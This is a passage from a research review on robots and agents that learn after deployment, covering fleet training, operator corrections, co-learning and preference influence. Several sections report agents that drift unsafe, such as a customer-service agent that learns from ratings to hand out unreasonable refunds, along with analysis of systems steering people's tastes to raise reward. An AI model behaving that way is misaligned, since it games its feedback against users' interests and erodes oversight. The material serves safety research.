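If two sequences start at a priority of 0.5, one that lies wholly inside one match rises to 1.44 and one that matches nothing falls to 0.44, so training uses the matching sequence about three times as often. If many robots keep failing to close the lid of a box, successful attempts at closing it soon dominate training.

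The study used AgiBot's two-armed G2 robots and π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Only the phone packaging task used all 96 robots. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data. They compared FERT with takeover training alone and with two methods that keep using human corrections: a version of RECAP, and RLT, which trains a small add-on using a single robot. Six operators also did each task by remote control. The table gives success rates in per cent.

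| Task (robots in FERT training) | Demonstrations only | With takeovers | RLT | RECAP version | FERT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging (16) | 35.8 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Clothes folding (16) | 65.0 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| Phone charging (16) | 15.8 | 60.0 | 75.8 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Stool assembly (32) | 63.3 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
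| Phone packaging (96) | 1.7 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 98.3 | 75.0 |

FERT did best on every task, but the methods used different amounts of data. In one day of training, FERT's 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packaging a phone. The RECAP version learned that task from 1,436 attempts in one round, and RLT from about 40. With 16 robots, FERT succeeded 104 times out of 120, compared with 102 for RLT. The results show that a large fleet can improve a great deal without new corrections, but not that FERT would beat RECAP or RLT on the same data.

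Adding robots also did not always help. FERT lowered the packaging policy's success rate from 79.2 per cent to 50.8 per cent with four robots and to 70.8 per cent with eight. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data as well as more variety, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. When the researchers switched off the matching step and let 16 robots learn from their successes at random, success fell to 64.2 per cent, also well below the starting rate. The paper includes a proof that copying successes improves a policy, but the proof covers one small update on fresh data under idealised conditions, and the real robots went through many updates on older data.

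### What one site's corrections mean for robots elsewhere

Corrections from a single robot can be a poor guide for the others. When Yu and colleagues trained on takeovers from one robot, success on stool assembly fell from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent, and on phone charging from 15.8 to 0.8. They suggest the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Pooling takeovers from four or eight robots raised success on stool assembly to 80 per cent, but with sixteen it dropped back to 63.3. The researchers think people may have been unable to monitor so many robots properly.

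Pooling averages out one operator's habits, but not what a whole site has in common. All the training robots were the same model and worked at one collection site. Tests on two more robots of that model show that the lessons carry over to another machine, which is useful because joints and cameras differ slightly from unit to unit. The tests don't show whether the lessons would suit another building or other people.

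Suppose the operators at one site always stand to the left of the bench and take over whenever a robot's arm swings that way. The policy that all the robots share learns to keep to the right. In a home where someone sits on the right, the robot then passes closer to that person because of corrections made by people who have never been there. The person has no record of those corrections and may reasonably think the robot is faulty. Sharing a policy also helps users, since one takeover can spare thousands of others the same mistake.

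Success labels reflect local standards in the same way. In most of the study's tests, a robot failed if it made no progress for more than eight seconds. If operators apply such a rule during training, a robot that waits for someone to move their hand counts as a failure, and the shared policy learns from the robots that didn't wait. The labels also come quickly, because the 96 robots together finished 24 attempts a minute and each attempt needed a label.

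### When the operator makes the mistake

RECAP normally uses a value network to determine which actions were good, but Amin and colleagues label all of a person's actions during a takeover as positive. They call this reasonable if experts always make good corrections, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections.

The RECAP version in the 96-robot study applies the exception even more strictly. Training hides the label on other actions 30 per cent of the time, but it never hides the positive label on a human action. If an operator grabs a tilting mug and swings it across someone's lap, the model trains on that swing as an example of good behaviour, even if the value network scored it badly.

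People were in control for 58.4 per cent of the frames in the phone-packaging data from the takeover stage, which the RECAP version reused, and for 74.6 per cent in flower arranging. The operators' skill varied. When six operators each tried to package 20 phones by remote control, two succeeded 19 times and another only 5 times. These trials tested whole tasks rather than corrections, so they don't measure how often corrections were wrong, but they make it hard to assume that every human action is worth copying.

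The researchers filtered the data in the takeover stage. They kept only successful attempts, skipped the first moments of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls, and left out the examples that the model fit least well. As Yu and colleagues note, a poor fit doesn't prove that the human action was wrong, so the last filter could also remove an unusual correction that was right.

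Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide such episodes more finely in *RePO-VLA*. Their method scores the movements that led to the mistake at 0 and the movements that repaired it at 1. It first trains on the repairs as separate episodes, so that the model does not learn to make the mistake as a step towards fixing it. They report that average success after deliberate disturbances rose from 20 to 75 per cent. The scoring separates the robot's error from the human repair, but a repair that lets the task continue still scores 1 even if it brings the robot too close to someone.

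Using the value network to score human actions would not fully solve the problem either. It could flag a clumsy takeover that wasted time, but it would also give a low score to an operator who deliberately took the slow route round a person. A second person could review takeovers before the robot is trained on them, or the operator could give a reason for each one, but either would add back some of the labour that these methods are meant to save.

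### Changing the network, adding a part or offering a setting

RECAP and FERT both retrain the main model, so one lesson can affect unrelated behaviour. Engineers can restore a saved earlier version (rollback), but that discards good lessons along with the bad one. RECAP restarts training from the general model, so engineers could also delete an unreliable operator's data and retrain, though this is slower.

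The RLT comparison method kept the main model frozen and trained a small network to adjust the robot's movements. In Yu and colleagues' version, the adjustments start at zero and have a fixed maximum, and the main model still controls the grippers. For phone charging, the network could adjust only the right arm. Engineers therefore know in advance how far the network can change any one movement, and they can restore the old behaviour by removing it. Small adjustments may still add up over a long task, so the arm could end up far from its original path.

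The add-on also limits how much the robot can improve. It raised performance on phone charging from 60.0 to 75.8 per cent but did not improve stool assembly. Having little data may be part of the reason, but a capped adjustment also cannot teach an arm an entirely new way of working.

Robots can adapt to some preferences without further training after deployment. GentleHumanoid, a controller for human-shaped robots, takes the force limit as an adjustable input. People can read and reverse this setting, like the explicit settings that Nguyen and colleagues describe. An inspector can also measure the robot's force to check that it stays within the limit. This check is necessary because a neural network that receives a limit as an input may not obey it in every situation. A separate mechanism that cuts the motors' force would give a firmer guarantee.

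A setting also covers only what its designers thought of. A force limit doesn't help someone who minds how close the robot comes. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues' robot arm couldn't learn about tilt because its list of features left out cup angle. Retraining can pick up preferences that nobody listed, which also makes it harder to inspect. It would be sensible to use settings for the limits that matter most to the people nearby, and retraining to improve the robot's skill within those limits.

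### Who decides what the robot learns

| System | Who sets the objective | What changes | Who starts the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Physical Intelligence writes the reward function, and raters judge success | The main model favours actions labelled positive, including all takeovers | The company, in rounds |
| FERT | Researchers choose the tasks and operators judge success | The main model copies the fleet's successes, especially those that resemble recent failures | Researchers start a run, and the system then updates the robots automatically |
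| RLT add-on | Researchers write the reward function and operators judge success | A small network learns capped adjustments | Researchers |
| RePO-VLA | Researchers decide how to score mistakes and repairs | The main model learns to favour movements that restore progress | Researchers |
| GentleHumanoid's force limit | Whoever adjusts the limit | One setting | The same person |

None of these systems chooses its own objective or decides that it needs retraining, so none is a self-upgrading robot in the strict sense. FERT comes closest because, once a run has begun, the robots receive new weights every 500 training steps without anyone approving each version, so a robot's policy may change during the day.

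## How do people change when they work with a robot that adapts to them?

Someone who works beside a robot every day learns where to stand, when to wait and which objections have any effect, and may come to want different things from it. Their corrections then depend partly on what the robot has been doing, so a robot that learns from those corrections is learning partly from its own past behaviour. The methods described so far don't account for this, because they treat the person as a fixed source of information.

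### Two partners who both learn

Van Zoelen and colleagues describe co-learning as two alternating stages. First the partners adapt to each other, often without noticing. Then they communicate about the adaptations, which makes them aware of what works and helps them keep it. For example, in the first stage a person might start to hold out a hand whenever a robot arm slows down. In the second, they might tell the arm to slow down whenever it is ready to hand over a cup.

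Their search-and-rescue experiment covered only the first stage. Twenty-four people each worked with a simulated robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift or break large rocks, while the person could lift only small ones but could foresee which rocks would fall on the victim. The robot learned by trial and error which of three ready-made strategies to use, guided by a reward that penalised delay and harm to the victim. Each pair played an easy level five times and then a harder level three times.

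Van Zoelen and colleagues compared 21 of the participants. Eight showed no sign of adapting to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting, and seven steered it deliberately, for example by waiting on top of a rock they wanted it to break. The robots that people steered learned to use the less obvious strategies before the harder level began. This suggests that a person's learning shapes the robot's, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically. The robot's learning may also have shaped the person's, since it is easier to discover how to make a robot break rocks if it already breaks them often. The results fully supported only one of the study's five expectations, that different people would find different ways of doing the task. Most of the robots did not clearly settle on a stable sequence of strategies.

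How people adapt is easier to see when the robot doesn't learn. In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021), 18 students each crossed a field with a large, heavy robot on a leash. An experimenter, in full view, drove the robot by fixed rules. The robot followed its own route or went for an object while the leash was slack, and gave way when the student pulled it tight. Each student-robot team started with 60 points, lost one every second and gained ten for each hidden virtual object it picked up. Only the robot's side knew where the objects were, while the student was the only one who could judge the route.

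Over four rounds, the students' ratings of how fluent the collaboration felt rose significantly. The robot followed the same rules in the last round as in the first, so the improvement must have come from the students, through adaptation or practice. Rising ratings are therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned anything about the person. Students who led more tended to rate the collaboration as less fluent, although the correlation was weak.

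In *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning* (van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues, 2024), a physical robot arm learned while handing an object to students. Six students each spent four ten-minute sessions taking the object with one hand while tracking an asteroid on a screen with the other. The arm had to learn when to approach, which way to turn its hand and when to let go. It gained at least 10 points for a successful handover, with a bonus for speed, and lost 10 for a failure. The student saw the same score, which was meant to give both partners the same goal.

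Two of the six students pursued a different goal. One said their main aim throughout was to train the robot, and let a handover succeed only if the robot released the object. The other worked out before the last session that the robot was learning by trial and error, and began failing on purpose to punish behaviour they disliked. The first student's team performed poorly, but the student rated the collaboration as relatively fluent, presumably because the training was going well.

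The robot's reward was the same whether a person failed deliberately or through clumsiness. Methods that infer reward weights from pushes have a similar weakness, because they assume that a push is meant to correct the current task. Someone who has worked out how a robot learns may push it to change how it behaves later. This gives people useful control, but it also means that their recorded corrections do not reliably show what they wanted at the time.

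Performance did not improve in the short term for most of the six teams. The researchers argue that co-learning should bring benefits over longer periods, which is plausible, but this experiment did not test it. Two teams clearly met all five of the researchers' conditions for co-learning, which included a shared goal and a similar pace of learning, although the paper's abstract reports three teams.

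### Teaching people what their robot knows

If people adapt without noticing, making the learning explicit might help. Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, wrote short exchanges to do this. They tested them in a simulated rescue task in which a member of the research team secretly played the robot. The exchanges improved people's understanding of their partner but did not make the collaboration more fluent or the teams more successful. Participants tended to treat the robot as a tool.

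Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, tried again with 45 people, this time with a program controlling the robot instead of a hidden human. Each partner lacked some facts that the other had. For instance, the robot was programmed with the signs of a coming earthquake, but not with the fact that mud slowed it down. One group had to learn from the robot's behaviour, such as when it moved back and forth in front of a jammed door. The other group could also exchange explanations and instructions with the robot, and a simulated headquarters prompted them to think about what the robot was doing.

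| What participants could do afterwards | Behaviour only | With designed exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Report that mud had slowed the robot | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| Say when a red cross appeared on their own figure | 3 of 22 | 11 of 20 |
| Say how to tell that an earthquake was coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| Predict where the robot would take shelter | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Choose the right place to shelter themselves | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |

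People clearly learned something from the exchanges, but the exchanges made no difference to any of the ratings of fluency and trust, to the feeling of being a team or to the team's performance. Participants who received them also rated their mental load higher, at 9.7 on a 20-point scale, against 6.6 for the others.

Better understanding is useful for oversight even if it doesn't help the team rescue people faster. But the experimenters chose in advance the few facts that each partner could learn, and the robot learned its facts only when a participant gave a cue it was programmed to accept. A robot that retrains a large network from experience can change in ways that nobody has written an explanation for.

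In her dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), van Zoelen had teams do the second stage in a shared record called the Collaboration Book. When people noticed a way of working that suited the team, they could write it down in a form the machine could carry out. Teams with the book improved more over time than teams without it, though not in more complex situations. Participants with the book also rated the collaboration much more positively, and they began to direct the machine instead of adapting to it.

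Van Zoelen regards this as a risk because it broke the mutual adaptation she was studying. For oversight, it looks more like an advantage, because the book gave people a readable list of what the machine was supposed to do in a given situation, and they used it to take charge. But a person who dictates every pattern may never find out that the machine had a better one.

### When should a robot insist?

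Sometimes the robot has better information than the person. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) consider a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick to clear bottles from a table. "Shared autonomy" means the person gives directions and the robot decides how to move. The person steers toward the left bottle, but the robot has information that the right one is a better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The robot can go along with the person, or it can move to the right and see whether they change their mind.

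The model describes the person with one number, their adaptability α. After seeing what the robot is doing, the person adopts the robot's goal with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. They judge the robot's goal only from its last few movements, since people do not weigh the whole history of an interaction. The robot cannot directly observe α or the person's goal, so it assigns probabilities to the possible values of each and updates them as the person moves the joystick.

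A robot rewarded only for finishing the task well would ignore the person's joystick input. When two partners carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so disagreement delays the task and gives the robot a reason to give way. With a joystick, only the robot's actions move anything, so overruling the person doesn't delay the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues add a penalty to the reward function for every step on which the robot appears to be pursuing a different goal from the person's. They do this to preserve trust, since people may stop using a robot that keeps overruling them.

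A made-up case shows how the penalty works. Suppose that insisting once costs 2, and that the robot gains 8 if the person switches to the better bottle. The expected result of insisting is:

```
8α − 2
```

This is positive when α exceeds 0.25, so the robot should insist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the person will switch. Now suppose the robot has just met this person and considers two types equally likely, one that switches half the time and one that switches a tenth of the time. The average chance is 0.3, so the robot insists. If the person holds firm, the stubborn type becomes more likely, the average falls to about 0.24 and the robot gives way. (The full method also plans several steps ahead and counts what the robot would learn about the person, so it may insist in cases where this simple rule would not.)

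In an experiment with 51 people and an assistive robot arm, teams using this method cleared a table significantly better than teams in which the robot always followed the participant's preference. Trust in the robot remained high. This suggests that a robot can steer people without losing their trust, at least when it is right about the task. The method assumes the robot is right, because the designers specify which bottle is the better choice.

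Two features of the model matter for oversight. First, whoever sets the penalty for insisting decides how readily the robot insists. If the penalty is 1 instead of 2, the threshold drops to a one-in-eight chance, and with no penalty, the robot insists whenever there is any chance at all. Second, α rises in the same way whether a person moves to the right bottle because they see that the left one is heavy or because they are tired of fighting the joystick. A robot that learns α from people who have given up will insist more often with them in future.

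### When the robot changes what satisfies people

A person who gives up the left bottle because the robot insists has changed their plan, but they still want a clear table. A robot's behaviour can also change what a person wants. This is harder to deal with if the robot's objective is to satisfy the person, because it can then succeed either by doing what they want or by changing what they want into something it can provide more easily.

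Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step, in which each action leads to a new situation and earns a reward. The reward function normally stays the same throughout. In their version, the *Dynamic Reward MDP*, the person's preferences are one of the things that can change:

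```
next situation, next preferences ~ T(s', θ' | s, θ, a)
reward at time t = R_θt(s_t, a_t)
```

Here, s is the situation, a is the system's action and θ is the person's current preferences. T gives the probability of each combination of new situation and new preferences. Because a appears in T, the system's action now can affect how the person will judge it later.

Imagine a home robot that works for someone who enjoys cooking. Each day for ten days it can either leave them to cook or take over the kitchen, and it receives a satisfaction score in the evening. These numbers are invented:

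- Leaving the person to cook scores 7 a day, which makes 70.
- Taking over scores 5 a day for two days, because the person misses cooking. By the third day they have got used to being served and like it, so taking over scores 9 a day for the remaining eight. The total is 10 + 72 = 82.

If the robot adds up each evening's score, taking over scores higher, 82 to 70. If it applies the preferences the person had at the start, taking over scores lower, 50 to 70, because every day of being served is still worth only 5. Both calculations use the same facts and differ only in whether they rely on the person's judgement on day one or the judgement of the person they become.

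A robot can learn to change people's tastes without being told to and without any concept of a taste. If it learns from many households that taking over early leads to higher satisfaction scores later, trial and error will favour taking over. Rewarding the robot for needing fewer corrections has the same flaw, because it gets the same reward whether it improves or people stop bothering to correct it.

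Whether the robot takes over depends on how far ahead it plans. After two days, taking over has earned 10 and leaving the person to cook has earned 14. Both have earned 28 after four days, and taking over is ahead from the fifth day. A robot that plans no more than three days ahead therefore has no reason to take over. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon can reduce unwanted influence but not eliminate it. If being served had scored 8 on the first day, even a robot that planned one day at a time would have taken over, shifting the person's tastes as a side effect.

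Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve a person whose preferences change. The table applies these definitions to the kitchen, on the assumptions that the person's tastes would have stayed the same without the robot and that the robot counts as doing nothing when it leaves the person to cook.

| Definition | Which preferences count | Choice in the kitchen |
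|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has on each day | Take over (82 to 70) |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with, applied to all ten days | Take over (90 to 70) |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leave them to cook (70 to 50) |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the robot's influence | Leave them to cook (70 to 50) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each day, but only for plans that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Leave them to cook |
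| Myopic reward | Today's, with no thought for tomorrow | Leave them to cook (7 to 5) |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has singled out as authoritative | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, since a plan must do at least as well as inaction by every set | Leave them to cook |

Most of the definitions protect the cook in this example, but Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either lean towards unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use. Scoring by initial preferences, for example, would hold the person to their first-day tastes for as long as the robot stayed. That may be harmless for ten days, but after ten years the person may have a good reason to dislike cooking, such as arthritis, and the robot would still be steering them towards it. Scoring by natural shifts avoids that mistake, but it requires estimating how the person would have changed without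 the robot, which nobody can observe.

The analysis shows mathematically that when a system's reward depends on judgements it can affect, it has an incentive to influence them. It does not show that any home robot has shifted its owner's tastes. The experiments with learning robots described above lasted only a few short sessions, too little time to show whether a lasting change of that kind occurs.

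### Influence that people ask for

One reply to the kitchen case is that people often want to be influenced. Pupils go to a music teacher partly to learn to enjoy music they now find dull. Patients in rehabilitation want someone to push them through exercises they will resent on the day. A robot that never changed anyone would be useless as a music teacher or a rehabilitation therapist.

The reply is right, and it makes the problem harder. Take a patient recovering from a stroke, whose robot can lift the cup for them or make them practise lifting it. Being served scores 7 a day. Practice scores 5 a day for two days and then 9, once the patient has come to enjoy managing alone. These scores are the same as in the kitchen example. Over ten days, practice totals 82 against 70 for being served when judged by each day's preferences, but only 50 against 70 when judged by the initial ones. Every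 definition except the privileged one therefore either permits both the kitchen takeover and the exercises that help the patient, or forbids both. The privileged definition can separate the cases, but only by leaving somebody else to decide which preferences are authoritative.

One might object that the scores treat an evening's satisfaction as everything a person wants, which leaves out what matters most. The patient signed up for rehabilitation because they wanted to recover, so that wish was among their initial preferences. If it is worth 30 on the same scale, practice scores 80 by those preferences, higher than being served. The cook had no such wish to lose interest in cooking, so the robot should still stay out of the kitchen.

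This is a good objection, and it suggests a practical test, which is whether the person asked for the change before it began. Approval afterwards is not enough, because the cook also approves on day ten. But the test has limits. A robot that learns only from daily corrections will detect a patient pushing the exercise handle away but have no record of what the patient agreed to a month earlier, unless someone stores that agreement separately and gives it more weight than the daily corrections. People also cannot consent to changes that neither they nor the designers foresaw. Nor does agreeing to an aim mean accepting every method of reaching it. For example, someone who agrees to regain the use of an arm has not agreed to become dependent on the robot's praise.

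The bottle experiment is acceptable for a different reason. The robot used what it knew about the table to help the person do something they already wanted to do. The same method would be less acceptable if it ran for months in a home, with a penalty low enough that the robot usually insisted on a choice that was "better" only because it suited its gripper.

### People as overseers

All these arrangements rely on people to notice when something is wrong and to object, but some older evidence suggests they may not. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people follow a guide robot through a building. For half of them, the robot navigated badly. Minutes later the researchers staged an emergency with smoke and a fire alarm, and all 26 followed the robot's directions, including those who had just watched it fail. In a smaller follow-up,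 the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

Emergencies are unusual, and people may have assumed that a robot in a smoke-filled building had been put there for a reason. But more recent work suggests that the problem also occurs outside evacuations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people identified enemies and civilians in briefly shown images and decided in a simulation whether to use lethal force. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

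In both studies people had to judge under uncertainty, and neither robot adapted to the participant. It is not known whether people over-trust a robot that has adapted to them for months, and there are reasons to expect either answer. Daily users see many small failures, which should make them more sceptical than a visitor. But a robot that learns from corrections removes the faults its user has noticed, so the remaining faults are the ones the user is worst at spotting.

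Over-trust also affects what the robot learns. If a robot arm learns only when people push it, a person who defers to it leaves its mistakes uncorrected. In a system that learns from success labels, an operator who assumes the robot had a reason for a strange movement may mark the attempt as a success, and the next version will make that movement more often. The same operator, by then used to the movement, may also have to approve the new version.

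Relying only on people who work with a robot every day would therefore be unwise. Someone unfamiliar with the robot could watch the same task and say what looks odd. Regular users could also be tested on whether they still know what the robot has learned. Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants to draw the route they expected the robot to take across a map and explain why, and a similar exercise would work here. A supervisor could also add a few deliberately faulty movements to a recording and count how many the regular users catch.

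## How can a robot's goal drift without anyone deciding to change it?

If an operator marks a robot's odd movement as a success, the next version is more likely to repeat it, even though nobody meant to change the robot's behavior. Drift needs even less human involvement when a system upgrades itself, because the system generates much of the experience it learns from.

The most detailed evidence comes from software. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-upgrading that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. The paper studies four things that an agent built on a large language model can change: the model itself, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). None of the agents studied had a body, so the results apply to robots only by analogy.

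### Self-training

In a training method called Absolute-Zero, a language model writes its own coding puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from the results, while a program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues tested models on harmful requests before and after this kind of training, and all became less safe. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two models and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so there was no obvious moment for someone to step in.

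They found a similar loss in SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

A model can become less safe this way even if its exercises contain nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow, so later training easily weakens it. Training on completed tasks also gives no credit for declining a task, and neither do the success labels that robots learn from.

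### Memory, and a goal learned from ratings

An agent can also drift while its neural network stays the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and store the strategies it found useful. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4 per cent of them without the stored strategies, but only 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its input. The share of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because useless or incomplete code counts as neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

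Another experiment tested whether agents would repeat whatever had earned good feedback. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In over 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had worked best before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the models made these unsafe choices without this history.

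The researchers designed these histories to be misleading, so the 60 per cent figure does not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with high ratings.

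In effect, the agent had learned a new goal from its ratings. Its owner wanted it to resolve complaints fairly, but the ratings measured that only roughly. Customers like getting money back, so refunds raise the ratings whether or not they are fair. An agent that chooses actions by looking up what earned high ratings will therefore start to offer refunds nobody asked for, even though its written instructions have not changed.

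A home robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a doctor has told someone to drink less coffee, but that person rates their robot arm every evening and gives it a higher rating on days when it brings an extra cup. If the arm stores that pattern, it may start bringing extra coffee unprompted. It would have learned to do something that raises its rating without serving the person's wider interests, whereas in the kitchen example the person's tastes changed.

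### Tools and workflows

Agents can write small programs, store them as tools and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool; in the second, a careless tool could do damage. For example, a tool for unpacking archive files may work well on an ordinary archive but let a malicious one write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

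Tools made from outside code were also a problem. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Even the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the time.

The workflow experiment is the most surprising because the final workflow looked harmless. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise an agent's work on coding problems. The final workflow had the agent write three independent answers and then select one. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, even when they were more harmful.

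A rough calculation shows why this matters. If each answer has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal and the selection step always prefers an actual answer, the agent refuses only when all three answers are refusals:

```
0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048
```

That is 4.8 per cent, close to the observed 5.6. The match may be partly luck, since three answers from the same model to the same request are not really independent. But the same thing could happen in a robot that drafts several plans and picks the most complete one, because a plan that stops to ask a person for permission will usually look less complete.

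### How well the remedies worked

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of drift. They gave a self-trained model extra safety training. They told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, to assess outside projects before importing them, and to consider safety when selecting an answer.

| What they measured (per cent) | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
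|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses from a self-trained model | Higher than with the remedy | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Refusals by the coding agent with memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Unsafe choices based on past feedback, average across models | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Refusals of malicious outside projects, best model | Not applicable | 7.28 | 69.0 |
| Refusals after the workflow search | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

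The remedies that the researchers tested all helped, but none restored the original level of safety in the cases that had one. The warning about outside projects helped most, probably because it specified exactly what to look for, but the agent still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. The researchers also proposed, but did not test, automatic security checks for tools that agents write themselves.

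### Tests with simulated household robots

*Safety in Embodied AI (2026)*, a survey, extends the same four kinds of drift to systems with bodies, but relies on Shao and colleagues' software results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using language models to plan tasks in a simulated household. The planners stored lessons from 269 harmless tasks, and the researchers then tested them on 269 hazardous ones. The neural networks did not change. All seven models became less safe, and the share of hazardous tasks they carried out rose by 3 to 12 percentage points.

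One hazardous task was to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The planner retrieved lessons for this task, including advice to focus on the main goal and to find an object before using it. This advice is sensible for finishing a task, but none of it helps the planner recognise a task it should refuse.

Stored lessons also make a planner's input longer, and length alone can affect how a language model behaves. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of hazardous tasks that planners carried out when they added to their memories as they worked.

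| Model | No stored lessons | Extra instructions only | Stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 22.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

The results suggest that the content of the lessons caused most of the harm. The comparison is imperfect because the extra instructions included clarifications and constraints that may have made the planners more careful.

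Some of the apparent drift was only an increase in ability. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which stored lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons mainly fixed the plan's format. Those planners had previously been harmless because they could not produce a usable plan.

In tests on web tasks, storing examples of refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A home robot with the same problem might refuse to carry hot drinks at all.

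Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a physical robot that upgrades itself. The household results come from planners that write lists of steps for a simulated body, so they don't show whether a robot's movements would drift in the same way.

### When a robot is wrong about its own body

Nguyen and colleagues argue that robots can drift in a fifth way, which software agents cannot: through an outdated model of their own body.

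Suppose a technician fits a robot arm with a gripper that is 4 centimetres longer than the old one, and nobody updates the body model. The arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from people. It proposes a faster route, and a simulation shows the gripper passing 12 centimetres from a seated person, but the real gripper passes 8 centimetres away. The arm now behaves as if the person's space mattered less, although its objective has not changed.

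Repeating the simulation would not reveal the error, because every run uses the wrong gripper length. The arm's records would also show a gap of 12 centimetres if it calculates the gripper's position from the same body model. The arm could then train on those records and treat the close pass as an example of safe behaviour. An outdated body model is more serious than an ordinary fault because it can make the checks that should catch other faults unreliable.

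Nguyen and colleagues present this as an argument, not an experimental finding, and they note that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the body model. An independent measurement would remove the circularity. For example, someone could move the gripper to a fixed mark on the table and compare its actual position with the software's estimate.

### Objectives that the system writes itself

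In all the cases so far, the written objective stayed the same. But some systems write their own objectives, usually because human feedback is expensive. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this is especially tempting in robotics. A language model can answer a maths question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Arm movements are harder to compare, and every physical attempt takes time and has to be set up again.

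In Eureka, the reward-writing system from 2023, a language model first reads the source code of a simulated environment. The system then repeats the loop described earlier, writing several candidate rewards, training a policy on each in simulation and revising the code according to the results. People can add their own feedback between rounds. Nguyen and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent over rewards written by human experts. A simulated robot hand also learned to spin a pen using Eureka's rewards.

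Later systems have automated other parts of training. Eurekaverse writes the practice environments, making obstacle courses harder as the robot improves, and its training carried over to a real robot. Reflective Self-Adaptation turns a model's explanation of a failure into a new reward while the robot is learning. It also keeps a separate way of learning from successful attempts, because a robot can exploit a faulty reward. EVOLVE-VLA moves further from readable code by using a trained network to judge the robot's progress.

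The advantage of readable code is that an inspector can see when someone, or something, has removed a penalty. The same change in a neural network could be spread over millions of numbers. But code that looks right can still reward the wrong behaviour. Here is a made-up reward for the cup-carrying arm:

```
reward = 10 · delivered − 0.5 · seconds − 4 · too_close
```

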